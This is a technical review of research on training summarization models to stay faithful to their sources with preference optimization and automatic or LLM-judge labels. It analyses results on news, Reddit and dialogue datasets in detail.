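
Ye and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the method removed. The table shows AlignScore on XSum for pairs made from the top two beam-search summaries:

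| Model | Before | SBERTScore only | SummaC-Conv only | Both, no filter | Both, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.2 | 86.1 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 82.5 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 |

Across both datasets and both kinds of pairs, training with one scorer lowered the model's AlignScore in 13 of 32 runs. Twelve of those 13 involved Llama or DeepSeek. These models make fewer errors on XSum, so fewer of their pairs contain a real difference in faithfulness, and more of the labels reflect the scorer's quirks. Training with two scorers raised AlignScore in all 16 runs even without the filter, though sometimes by only 0.1.

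The filter discarded between 27% and 37% of the pairs, depending on the model and dataset. Two random scorers would disagree on half, so these two agree more often than chance. Their agreement may not reflect faithfulness alone, because both also tend to reward summaries that stay close to the source's wording.

Ye and colleagues write that filtering improved the results further, which is true on average. The filter raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in five, four of them with BART and GPT-J on TL;DR. The median change was a gain of 0.7 points. The gains on XSum were large for BART (8.1 and 6.2 points for the two kinds of pairs) and for GPT-J with greedy pairs (5.8 points).

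The form of the DPO loss may explain why leaving the filter out often does little harm. Without it, a pair on which the scorers disagree apparently enters the training data twice, once with each label. The two losses then add up to

$$-\log \sigma(m) - \log \sigma(-m),$$

where $m$ is the margin. This sum is lowest at $m = 0$, when the model favors neither summary more than the reference model did. Contradictory labels therefore act mostly as a brake. They don't push the model in a wrong direction, as a single scorer's mistake does, but they take up part of the training and hold the model near its starting point. That would cost the most where a model has a lot to learn, as BART does on XSum.

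### Are nearly identical summaries bad training pairs?

After the score collapsed to 51.96, Choi and colleagues recommended pairing summaries that clearly differ. Ye and colleagues recommend the opposite. To compare the two approaches, they trained BART, which initially scored 61.9, on XSum with three kinds of pairs. They labeled the pairs either by MPO's fixed rule, which always prefers the top beam-search summary, or by the two scorers with the filter.

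| Summaries in the pair | Similarity (maximum 100) | Fixed rule | Scored labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two from beam search | 94.0 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| Beam search and greedy | 82.6 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| Beam search and random sample | 34.9 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

BART collapsed when it was trained on pairs of beam-search and greedy summaries labeled by the fixed rule, as GPT-J had under that rule. Labeling the same kind of pair with automatic scores instead raised BART to 86.1, so the similarity of the paired summaries probably wasn't the only cause of the collapse.

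The filter discards some pairs, so the two columns do not use exactly the same data. But the runs with a single scorer and no filter show that the labels were at fault, not the difference in data. On beam-search and greedy pairs, BART reached 75.0 with SBERTScore alone and 81.7 with SummaC-Conv alone.

The same result holds for GPT-J on Reddit posts, the model and data of the original collapse. Training on beam-search and greedy pairs with scored labels raised its score to 93.8. The two groups used different training set-ups, but the comparison is reasonable because their SFT versions of GPT-J scored almost the same (89.21 and 89.6).

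The fixed rule often mislabels such pairs. Greedy summaries are nearly as faithful as beam-search ones on average (58.9 against 61.9 for BART on XSum), so the greedy summary must be the better one in many pairs. Wrong labels alone could explain a lack of improvement but would hardly explain a collapse. The collapse may have happened because the rule errs in a consistent direction. If beam search tends to write shorter or blander sentences than greedy decoding, every pair trains the model to do the same, whether or not this makes its summaries more faithful. Scoring sometimes labels the greedy summary as better, which partly cancels this effect. The top two beam-search summaries differ less systematically because they come from the same procedure, which would explain why the fixed rule left BART unchanged at 62.0 on those pairs.

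When the rejected summary is a random sample, the beam-search summary is nearly always better, so the fixed rule is mostly right. Scored labels add only 5.6 points in this case, and the pairs are too easy for BART to learn much from. Near-identical pairs therefore work better than dissimilar ones when the labels are good, but can work much worse when they are not. Ye and colleagues suspect that similarity helps only up to a point, since greedy pairs did about as well overall as the even closer beam-search pairs.

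The same finding makes one of their comparisons unfair. Their main results test MPO only on closely worded pairs, which Choi and colleagues had warned against. GPT-J lost 6.2 points on XSum in that test, but Choi and colleagues had measured a gain of 1.25 when they used random samples as the rejected summaries. For BART, a fairer comparison uses MPO's result with random samples, 66.4, and scored labels still do 20 points better.

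### Lower marks for overall quality

For 500 sources from each dataset, Ye and colleagues also asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini) to compare summaries written before and after training. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Model | XSum, AlignScore gain | XSum, win rate | TL;DR, AlignScore gain | TL;DR, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | +24.7 | 51.4% | +9.3 | 47.2% |
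| GPT-J | +16.1 | 44.2% | +4.2 | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.2 | +2.6 | 42.0% | +2.1 | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | +0.7 | 39.0% | +1.8 | 40.8% |

ChatGPT preferred the earlier summaries in seven of the eight cases. With 500 comparisons, chance can move a win rate by about four points in either direction, so both BART results and the GPT-J result on TL;DR are close to ties, while the other five are real losses. The models that gained the least faithfulness also lost the most overall quality. On XSum, the training raised DeepSeek's AlignScore by only 0.7 points, and its new summaries lost about three in five comparisons.

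When ChatGPT explained its choices, it mostly praised the earlier summaries for containing more detail. Ye and colleagues agree that their summaries leave out some details to reduce the risk of errors. They consider this a trade-off that depends on how much an application values accuracy over style. It is hard to tell from these results how many of the missing details were true.

The comparison doesn't test faithfulness, because the prompt asked ChatGPT which summary better covered the important points without unnecessary detail, and told it to choose the more faithful one only if neither was good. In a separate analysis, ChatGPT looked for factual errors and found many more error-free summaries after training, and mostly fewer errors in names and numbers, in relationships between people or events, and in quantities. But LLM judges miss many errors of this kind, and no person checked the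 faithfulness of any summary in the study. Marking even 100 summaries by hand, as in the clinical studies, would make BART's 24.7 points much easier to trust.

Early in their work, Ye and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with the scorer's output as a direct reward. The model often lost its earlier abilities unless both the summarizer and the scorer were large. This never happened when they trained on the pairs with DPO.

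### Subtler errors and newer models

Feng, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factual Consistency of News Summarization by Contrastive Preference Optimization*, argue that larger models need a different approach because they make different errors. Compared with models like BART, LLMs make fewer silly mistakes and more sophisticated ones, such as claiming a cause that the article does not give, adding false details or overgeneralizing. The bridge summary that blames heavy lorries contains an error of this type. Traditional detectors have trouble with such errors, which is a problem for labels from lightweight scorers.

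Feng and colleagues' method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), tries to separate a model's tendency to write faithful content from its tendency to write fake content. They combine it with training based on probing, which normally means reading information out of a model's internal activations, to make the model better at telling the two tendencies apart. They want the summarizer itself to recognize invented details, so that it relies less on an outside scorer. They reported in 2024 that CPO makes news summaries significantly more reliable, but this may not hold for newer models.

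Small open models still make many errors when summarizing news. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* used GPT-4o to mark every unsupported passage in summaries by four such models. GPT-4o found at least one in 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and 25% of its XSum summaries. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 64% and 70%.

Most of the words in these flawed summaries were fine. In the unfaithful summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o marked only 8% of the tokens on CNN/DailyMail and about 12% on XSum, whereas DPO lowers the probability of the rejected summary as a whole. The span-level study therefore trained on the marked passages directly. It compared three methods, and the best was unlikelihood training, which adds the loss

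$$-\sum_{t \in H} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\big)$$

for the set $H$ of marked tokens. The loss grows as the model becomes more confident in a marked token, and it ignores the rest of the flawed summary. All three methods made summaries more faithful than SFT on error-free summaries alone. Near-identical pairs work toward the same end by a different route, since the words that two summaries share in the same context cancel out in the DPO margin.

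The most recent DPO results on news come from Lakara and colleagues, whose rejected summaries contained artificial errors. DPO did not improve on SFT for Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or more. At 3 billion, GPT-4o rated the DPO model slightly lower than the SFT model, at 3.43 versus 3.52 for completeness and 4.09 versus 4.22 for relevance. Tuning $\beta$ also had little effect, as seven values between 0.2 and 0.8 changed the faithfulness of the 1.5-billion model by less than 0.02.

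Before any training, 95% of the claims in the 7-billion-parameter model's summaries were supported. If a summary contains four claims and each has a 95% chance of being supported, about 19% of summaries still contain an error, close to the 17% that GPT-4o found for Llama-3.1-8B. The measure can hardly detect further improvement, because it gives an average of only 0.97 to summaries in which people found no errors. Counting the summaries with at least one error, preferably by hand, would be a better test for models this good.

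Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and the closest evidence for a newer model comes from question answering over retrieved passages. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on pairs ranked by an automatic checker. The share of supported sentences rose from 87.1% to 94.6%, but the answers became shorter and contained more text copied from the passages. They contained the correct short answer 41.8% of the time, down from 45.5%.

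A developer can also use a scorer without training anything. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, assemble a summary from several attempts:

1. The model writes several summaries of the same source.
2. A program splits them into sentences and scores each one for relevance and for support in the source.
3. It picks a fixed number of sentences that score well without repeating one another.
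4. It puts them in the order in which the source covers their content.

On the articles in FaithBench, this raised BART's AlignScore from 88.92 to 93.94. When Llama-3-8B summarized several news articles at once, its AlignScore rose from 59.04 to 72.56. As with DPO, overlap with the reference summaries fell. Unlike Ye and colleagues, Wang and colleagues also had people compare the summaries without knowing which system had written them. The raters found the assembled summaries more consistent with the source, more relevant, clearer and more concise, but slightly less coherent, as one would expect when sentences come from different drafts.

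Selection requires writing and scoring several drafts for every new article, while DPO requires scoring only once. But selection can't damage the model, and a weak scorer can be replaced without new training. Even within DPO, better decoding can matter as much as the preference pairs. When Choi and colleagues tested BART on XSum, a slower decoding method that looks ahead for faithful continuations scored 67.78 without preference training, compared with 66.42 for MPO with ordinary beam search. Using the slower method's summaries as the chosen ones in MPO brought the score to 68.85.

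## What must an LLM judge be asked for its labels to help?

Training on labels from scorers that need little compute helped BART a lot but Llama-3.2 only a little, as Llama-3.2's errors are subtler. An LLM judge should catch more of those errors, but its labels depend on what it is asked. A developer can ask which of two summaries is better, ask for a rating, or ask whether the source supports each sentence. In the largest experiment comparing these questions, training on the labels from one of them left the summarizer less faithful than before.

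### Asking which summary is better

Bai and others introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in 2022 for a chat assistant, using a mix of human and LLM labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested whether LLM labels alone could replace human ones on three tasks, including summarizing Reddit posts. They gave the judge, the large version of Google's PaLM 2, a post and two summaries, and used the probabilities it assigned to answering "1" or "2" as the label. Because the order of the summaries can sway a judge, they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train the smallest version of PaLM 2.

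Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained on LLM labels to those of the SFT model 71% of the time. For the model trained on human labels, the figure was 73%. Raters split evenly when they compared the two trained models directly. Lee and colleagues estimated that LLM labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

The judge's size affected its agreement with people more than it affected the quality of the summarizer trained on its labels. On pairs that people had already labeled, the large PaLM 2 agreed with them 78.0% of the time, the small version 73.8% and the extra-small one 62.7%. People agree with one another on 73% to 77% of such pairs, but the test kept only pairs where the human labeler had been confident, which probably made agreement easier. A summarizer trained on the extra-small judge's labels still beat the SFT model in 68% of comparisons, compared with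 71% for the large judge's labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps many of the weak judge's mistakes were random and partly canceled out over thousands of pairs.

Changes to the prompt made less difference. Detailed instructions raised agreement from 76.1% to 77.4%, and having the judge explain its reasoning first brought it to 78.0%. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement to 69.8%. Examples had helped FaithJudge a lot, but its examples came from the same article as the summary under review.

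These results don't measure faithfulness directly, because the prompt covered coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality together, and the raters also ranked summaries by overall quality. Lee and colleagues noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as a poster's age, when the RLAIF model did not. But when annotators compared 70 examples blind, the two models' scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence did not differ significantly.

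### Four ways to question the judge

Song and colleagues varied the question they asked the judge. Their dataset, FeedSum, has 2,000 sources from each of seven collections: CNN/DailyMail news, WikiHow guides, government reports, medical papers, DialogSum, MediaSum and MeetingBank. Thirteen models wrote 182,000 summaries of these sources, and about 125,000 remained after the researchers removed sources too long for the judge and cases where its answer was unusable. In an earlier project, equally detailed human labels for 2,025 summaries cost over $30,000. At that rate, labeling 125,000 would have cost more than $1.8 million.

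They judged all the summaries in four ways:

1. Small judge, one rating. Llama3-8B rates the summary from 1 (bad) to 5 (perfect) and returns only the number.
2. Large judge, one rating. Llama3-70B answers the same prompt.
3. Large judge, three ratings. Llama3-70B gives separate ratings from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, with a definition and a few steps to follow for each.
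4. Large judge, detailed checks. Llama3-70B runs FineSurE, which gives a verdict on each sentence and also compares the summary with a list of key facts.

In the detailed checks, the judge writes a one-sentence reason for each verdict and then names the type of error, such as a wrong entity or information from outside the source. A separate prompt breaks the dataset's reference summary into at most 16 short key facts. Completeness is the share of key facts that the summary contains, and conciseness is the share of summary sentences that contain at least one key fact.

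For each way of judging, Song and colleagues built 92,000 pairs with their threshold-and-gap rule and trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on them with DPO. The first column of numbers in the table gives the correlation between the judge's scores for individual summaries and human scores on UniSumEval, a separate set of labeled summaries. The other two show the average share of supported sentences in the trained model's summaries, as judged by people and by an automatic check.

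| Labels for training | Judge's correlation with people | Faithfulness, human check | Faithfulness, automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | | 0.902 | 0.864 |
| Small judge, one rating | 0.358 | 0.868 | 0.836 |
| Large judge, one rating | 0.470 | 0.947 | 0.878 |
| Large judge, three ratings | 0.589 | 0.925 | 0.889 |
| Large judge, detailed checks | 0.649 | 0.980 | 0.931 |

The human check covered only 70 summaries per model, ten from each collection, with three annotators on each task. If those summaries averaged three sentences, annotators would have rejected about 21 of 210 sentences from the untrained model and 4 from the model trained on detailed checks. That gap is too large to attribute to chance. But the models trained on one rating and on three ratings would differ by only about five sentences, and the automatic check ranks them in the opposite order. So there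 is no good evidence that splitting a rating into three made the summarizer more faithful, even though it brought the judge's scores closer to people's.

The drop with the small judge also amounts to only about seven sentences in the human check, but it appears in the automatic check of 1,400 sources and in a repeat with GPT-4o as the evaluator (0.864 to 0.843). When Song and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on the same labels, its faithfulness fell from 0.558 to 0.507.

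The small judge was the same model as the one being trained, so it may have missed its own kinds of error. Training on its ratings still raised completeness from 0.636 to 0.669 and conciseness from 0.784 to 0.826 in the human check. This fits the RLAIF study, where the smallest judge succeeded and raters looked at overall quality. A small model may recognize a better summary and still overlook an unsupported statement in it.

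The automatic check also has a weakness, because it used Llama3-70B with FineSurE, the same model and procedure that produced the detailed labels. GPT-4o ranked the four trained models in the same order but gave the best one 0.901 for faithfulness instead of 0.931, which cuts the gain over the untrained model from 0.067 to 0.037.

Song and colleagues released the models trained on detailed checks as SummLlama3, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and report that the smaller one outperforms the ordinary Llama3-70B. The smaller model scored higher on conciseness with every evaluator, including people (0.959 against 0.792). On faithfulness, people rated it higher (0.980 against 0.953), Llama3-70B rated the two equal, and GPT-4o rated it lower (0.901 against 0.925).

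### What the ratings taught the model

The small judge gave most summaries a 3 or a 4, whoever wrote them. The large judge rarely gave a summary by an LLM less than 4. Its low ratings went mostly to the three older models, BART, Pegasus and Flan-T5, and the pairs inherited this pattern:

| Labels | Chosen summaries written by LLMs | Rejected summaries written by LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge, one rating | 89.3% | 39.3% |
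| Large judge, one rating | 93.8% | 25.6% |
| Large judge, three ratings | 94.9% | 18.8% |
| Large judge, detailed checks | 80.7% | 69.1% |

Ten of the 13 summarizers were LLMs, so LLMs wrote roughly 77% of all the summaries. With detailed checks, LLMs' shares of the preferred and rejected summaries are both fairly close to that figure. With the large judge's ratings, older models wrote most of the rejected summaries, so DPO could learn to tell the summaries in these pairs apart by style alone, the risk described earlier. That would explain why these ratings helped less than the same judge's detailed checks.

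This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A direct test would remove the three older models' summaries and train on the remaining ratings. Unlike the ratings, the detailed checks also make the judge give a reason for each sentence and name the type of error, and they use the human-written reference summary. Song and colleagues didn't try detailed checks with the small judge, so their results can't show whether a precise question would make up for a weak model.

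Key facts taken from reference summaries can include details the source does not support, a problem with references that the first section described. Song and colleagues print one training pair in full, built from a radio interview about a visit by Pakistan's president to Washington. The chosen summary, by GPT-4-turbo, scored 100% for faithfulness, 60% for completeness and 100% for conciseness. The rejected one, by Mistral-7B, scored 25%, 60% and 50%, and it mentions an attack on the US embassy in Islamabad that is not in the transcript. The label is right, but one of the two key facts missing from the chosen summary, that officials described the visit as private, is also missing from the printed transcript, so a summarizer could get credit for including it only by adding an unsupported claim.

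References can also be very short. Those from WikiHow average 6.6 words and 1.4 key facts. If a reference has one key fact and only one sentence of a three-sentence summary states it, the summary scores 33% for conciseness, however useful the other two sentences are. On such sources, the score favors one-sentence summaries.

### Judging one quality at a time

The pairs from the detailed checks depend on the average of three scores. Song and colleagues also built pairs from each score separately and trained a model on each set. They then merged these three models by averaging their adapters. The table uses the automatic check, and its last column is the mean of the other three:

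| Score that decided the pairs | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.632 |
| Faithfulness | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 | 0.735 |
| Completeness | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 | 0.641 |
| Conciseness | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 | 0.754 |
| Average of the three | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.735 |
| Merged model | 0.902 | 0.608 | 0.591 | 0.700 |

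Training on a single score gave the best result on the quality that score measured. Training for conciseness hurt the other qualities most, since the resulting model included only 49% of the key facts, down from 58%. Training for completeness made the model slightly less faithful, probably because a summary that covers more has more chances to be wrong.

Training for faithfulness alone lowered completeness by only 0.006 here, and it raised conciseness more than training on the average score did. The model trained on the average scored 0.011 lower on faithfulness and 0.037 higher on completeness than the model trained for faithfulness alone. Many developers would accept that trade, but the difference is smaller than you would expect from the usual warning about optimizing a single quality.

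The mean score is a poor guide to which model is best. The model trained for conciseness has the best mean but leaves out half of the key facts. Song and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights may not be the best way to combine the scores.

### How many pairs, and which training method?

Faithfulness rose from 0.864 to 0.914 with 13,000 preference pairs and to 0.937 with 23,000, then stayed at about 0.93 with 46,000 and 92,000. The later pairs mainly improved conciseness, from 0.611 at 23,000 pairs to 0.659 at 92,000. Song and colleagues suggest about 50,000 pairs, but a developer who cares mostly about faithfulness could apparently stop at half that.

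The content of the pairs mattered more than their number. Training on about 1,000 human-labeled pairs from UniSumEval raised the mean of the three scores from 0.632 to 0.666. Training on the clinical pairs of SYNFAC-EDIT, which GPT models made by editing reference summaries, lowered it to 0.624. Song and colleagues attribute this drop to the dataset's small size and medical focus. Size can't be the main reason, since training on a sample of 5,000 FeedSum pairs, as many as SYNFAC-EDIT has, gave a mean of 0.702. The main reason could well be the clinical focus or the artificial errors.

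Song and colleagues also compared DPO with SFT, KTO and proximal policy optimization (PPO). They trained with SFT on either the human references or the summary with the highest average score for each source. KTO learns from single outputs labeled good or bad, and PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that needs a separate reward model.

| Training of Llama3-8B | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
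|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| SFT on human references | 0.774 | 0.496 | 0.666 |
| SFT on the best-scored summaries | 0.894 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| PPO | 0.842 | 0.558 | 0.426 |
| KTO | 0.809 | 0.593 | 0.788 |
| DPO | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 |

SFT on the best-scored summaries improved faithfulness much less than DPO did, and it made the model copy more from the source. The untrained model scored 0.696 on a measure of how many word sequences in a summary do not occur in the source, compared with 0.691 for DPO and 0.588 for SFT on the best-scored summaries. SFT on human references reduced faithfulness by 0.09, more than any other method in the table.

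PPO probably failed more because of its reward model than because of reinforcement learning itself. Song and colleagues built the reward model from Llama3-8B, and its scores correlated at only 0.781 with those of the 70-billion-parameter judge. PPO therefore learned from a noisy approximation of the labels that DPO used directly, and five times as many training steps did not help.

KTO nearly matched DPO on the mean of the three scores (0.730 against 0.735), but it gained conciseness and lost faithfulness. Song and colleagues think a method based on absolute labels concentrates on the weakest quality, which for Llama3-8B was conciseness. If so, KTO would be safer with labels based on faithfulness alone, but they did not test this. The result also somewhat weakens the earlier case for pairing KTO with an entailment scorer.

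### Feedback for revising a summary

A judge's verdicts on each sentence can show where the errors are as well as which summary is better. *ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, used this feedback to train a model that revises summaries. The pipeline runs FineSurE on a summary, then gives the revising model, Llama-3.1-8B, the source, the summary, the sentences judged unfaithful or unnecessary, and the missing key facts.

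Yun and colleagues made training examples by having a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, revise flawed summaries with the best available summary of each source as a guide. They told it to question the feedback instead of simply following it. They kept only revisions that were fully faithful and better than the original on all three qualities, which left 7,700 of 29,000 examples.

The next table shows the results on UniSumEval in percent, with GPT-4o as the evaluator. Every row after the first uses feedback from the small judge, Llama-3.1-8B. Only the model in the last row had any training in revision:

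| Feedback given to the revising model | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 |
| Faithfulness only | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| Completeness only | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 |
| Conciseness only | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 |
| All three at once | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 |
| All three, after ReFeed training | 82.7 | 60.0 | 83.4 |

The small judge was useful here, although a judge of the same size lowered faithfulness in FeedSum when it gave one overall rating. The two cases also differ in model version (Llama-3.1 versus the older Llama3) and task (revising versus DPO), so this is only indirect evidence that precise questions help a weak judge. Feedback from the stronger 70-billion-parameter judge helped more, and the reviser trained with it reached 84.6 for faithfulness.

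Feedback on completeness alone improved faithfulness almost as much as feedback on faithfulness did, possibly because adding correct sentences raises the share of supported sentences even if every error stays. Counting the unsupported sentences would show whether the revisions removed any.

Two earlier revision methods that aimed only at faithfulness, DCR and ACUEval, raised it by about 3 points but lowered completeness by 3.6 and 2.6 points, respectively. That loss is larger than the one from FeedSum's faithfulness-only training. A reviser can delete an unfaithful sentence altogether, along with any key facts in it.

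### Using the whole score

DPO reduces the judge's detailed scores to a single fact, which summary won. Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, kept more of the information by ranking several summaries of the same source. They sort the candidates by score, so that summary 1 is the best, and minimize

$$L_{\text{MR}} = \sum_{k} \sum_{j>k} \max\big(0,\; s_j - s_k + \lambda (j-k)\big),$$

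where $s_k$ is the model's average log-probability per token for summary $k$. The loss is zero once every better summary is more probable than every worse one by a margin that grows with the distance between their ranks. For example, suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.1 and three summaries, from best to worst, have average log-probabilities of −1.0, −0.8 and −1.5. Only the first two are in the wrong order, so the loss is $-0.8 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 0.3$. DPO, by contrast, always gains by widening the gap within a pair. The ranking loss also needs no reference model. All but one of the candidates come from FeedSum, and the last comes from the model in training, which gives it some contact with its own mistakes.

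Liu and colleagues wanted users to be able to choose between a complete summary and a concise one. A summary that scores 0.9 on one quality and 0.1 on the other has the same total as one that scores 0.5 on both, so they added loss terms that reward the balance requested in the prompt. Their main training uses only completeness and conciseness because, they argue, current models already do reasonably well on faithfulness.

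Liu and colleagues independently tested SummLlama3 and found that it wrote overly concise summaries in every setting, even when the prompt asked for completeness. That fits the original results, where the automatic check found a gain of 0.209 in conciseness and only 0.031 in completeness. Their own model followed the prompt better. When five annotators picked the more complete summary from pairs with equal numbers of sentences, their choices matched the requested setting 85% of the time. The ranking improved less. The median rank correlation between a model's probabilities and the judge's scores was 0.00 for the original Llama, 0.04 for SummLlama3 and 0.15 for their version. Liu and colleagues warn that their method depends heavily on FineSurE and would also learn its biases.

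Other researchers skip stored labels and use the judge's score as a reward during training. Lee and colleagues had already tried this in 2023, with the smallest PaLM 2 rating each new summary from 1 to 10. Instead of taking the most likely rating, they averaged all ten, weighted by the judge's probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x).$$

If the judge gives one summary a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 9, its weighted score is 8.3. A summary with a 90% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 7 gets 7.9. Both would get an 8 if the judge gave whole-number ratings. Weighted scores avoid this rounding, which may be part of the trouble with FeedSum's ratings. Raters preferred a model trained directly on weighted scores to the SFT model 74% of the time, and to a model that learned from the same judge through a reward model 60% of the time.

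More recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that rewards each output relative to the average of several outputs for the same input. The model therefore learns from differences between its own current summaries. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) applies GRPO to LLMs without SFT first. It scores summaries on several qualities with UniEval, a trained evaluator, and combines the scores through hypervolume. In the simplest case this means multiplying the scores instead of adding them, so 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09 while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. A summarizer then gains little by improving one quality while worsening another. The method also constrains summary length.

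*SUMONE* (2026) asks the judge a different question. It trains a summarizer to compress the history of an AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps and needs a record of what it has done. The training hides blocks of that history, and a second, frozen model tries to reconstruct them. The judge then compares each reconstruction with the original block and scores how much of it is correct (precision) and how much of the block it recovers (recall). On its own this would favor long summaries that keep nearly everything, so the reward subtracts a penalty for length:

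$$R(S) = Q(S) - \lambda \frac{|S|}{L_{\max}},$$

where $Q(S)$ is the quality of the reconstruction, $|S|$ the length of the summary and $L_{\max}$ the maximum length. No one has to decide in advance which facts are key, which avoids FeedSum's dependence on reference summaries. But the judge never checks the summary's own sentences against the history, so it would miss an unsupported statement that does not affect the reconstruction.

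## Do the gains hold for dialogues and meetings?

Conversations make up 6,000 of FeedSum's 14,000 sources, but Song and colleagues report only averages over all seven collections, so their results can't show whether the gains hold for dialogue. Three smaller studies suggest that training on automatic signals helps there too, but the evidence is much more limited than for news. Only one of the three used DPO, and it did not measure faithfulness separately. None of the three had people check the summaries.

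### What goes wrong in a conversation

Suppose council leader Tom Lund, engineer Janet Pell and Mia Ross from the bus company are in a group chat about the Mill Road bridge. Tom writes, "Janet, can you send Mia the inspection report?" Janet replies that she is on site all day and will get Omar to do it. Mia asks whether buses can use the bridge again from the 14th. Tom answers, "Would be great, but check with her first," and Mia writes, "ok, fingers crossed."

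A summarizer might write, "Janet will send Mia the inspection report, and buses will return to the bridge on the 14th." Both claims are wrong, because Janet passed the job to Omar and the 14th was only a suggestion that she still has to approve. A summarizer has to combine Tom's request with Janet's reply to get this right, since neither message alone contains the whole fact. It also has to work out that "her" means Janet, even though Mia wrote the previous message.

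Real summaries contain the same mistakes. In *Exploring the Factual Consistency in Dialogue Comprehension of Large Language Models*, She, Huang and colleagues (2023) had annotators check five LLMs' summaries of 150 chats from SAMSum, a dataset of messenger-style conversations. Of the 750 summaries, 26.8% contained an error. The rate was 16% for ChatGPT, 11.3% for GPT-4, which they added later, and 9.3% for the human-written references. The most common error was a missing, added or wrong participant. In one chat, Maya asks Boris to bring in the washing, and Boris says he isn't home and will tell Brian. When asked who would bring it in, ChatGPT answered Boris.

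Summaries of longer conversations contain further kinds of error. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) tested five LLMs on summarizing specific topics in 50 interviews from MediaSum and 50 council meetings from MeetingBank. Professional linguists checked all 3,966 summary sentences. Some summaries presented one guest's opinion as fact, and others presented a possibility as an event, such as a judge allowing students to graduate when the ruling only meant that they might. On the main topics, GPT-3.5-Turbo made at least one error in 22.2% of its interview summaries and 10.9% of its meeting summaries. The averages for all five models were 37.2% and 30.4%.

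It is harder to say how much worse summarizers do on conversations than on news. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (2024) used Llama-3-70B to give one of two labels to every sentence of about 100,000 summaries by ten models. If the rarer label marks an error, as seems likely, the error rate was 33% for DialogSum, 26% for MeetingBank and 17% for MediaSum, against 11% for CNN/DailyMail. But it was also 25% for WikiHow, which contains no dialogue. DialogSum and WikiHow have the shortest sources, so length may explain part of the difference. The labels also come from a model that may misread conversations.

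### How reliable are the scorers here?

An entailment scorer could easily rank a wrong summary of the bridge chat above a correct one. SummaC compares each summary sentence with one source sentence at a time, so it would find little support for the correct statement "Omar will send Mia the inspection report." Only Janet's reply mentions Omar, and it names neither Mia nor the report. The wrong statement, "Janet will send Mia the inspection report," repeats nearly every word of Tom's request. Asking someone to do something does not entail that they will do it, but an NLI model trained mostly on written statements may still give the match a high score.

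AlignScore's larger chunks would hold the whole chat, so at least the request and the reply would be together. A council meeting fills several chunks, though, so a request and its reply may fall into different ones.

Tang and colleagues tested scorers and judges on their annotated summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent for whole summaries of main topics:

| Method | Interviews | Council meetings |
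|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 62.7 | 58.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 61.2 | 52.4 |
| AlignScore | 65.5 | 63.4 |
| WizardLM-13B, the best open LLM | 57.0 | 54.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4 | 63.7 | 74.7 |

Both versions of SummaC did much better on their developers' own datasets. Dialogue is probably not the only reason for the drop, because AlignScore did even worse on the difficult articles in FaithBench. These scorers do poorly on LLM-written summaries of any kind of text.

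Judges and scorers did better when the LLMs had to summarize a topic that the conversation barely touched. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 78.9% for interviews and 83.1% for meetings. On such topics, most of the summarizers invented material, which was the easiest kind of error to detect. A statement credited to the wrong speaker or an overstated proposal is harder to catch, because every word of it may appear in the transcript.

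The small scorers caught more errors of every type than GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 did. GPT-4 was more accurate in most of the tests, so it must have raised fewer false alarms. It was also the only LLM that gave nearly the same verdicts across three runs. Its agreement with itself was 0.96 on interviews and 0.90 on meetings, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.57 and 0.59 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Asking the LLM judges to explain their verdicts didn't make them more accurate.

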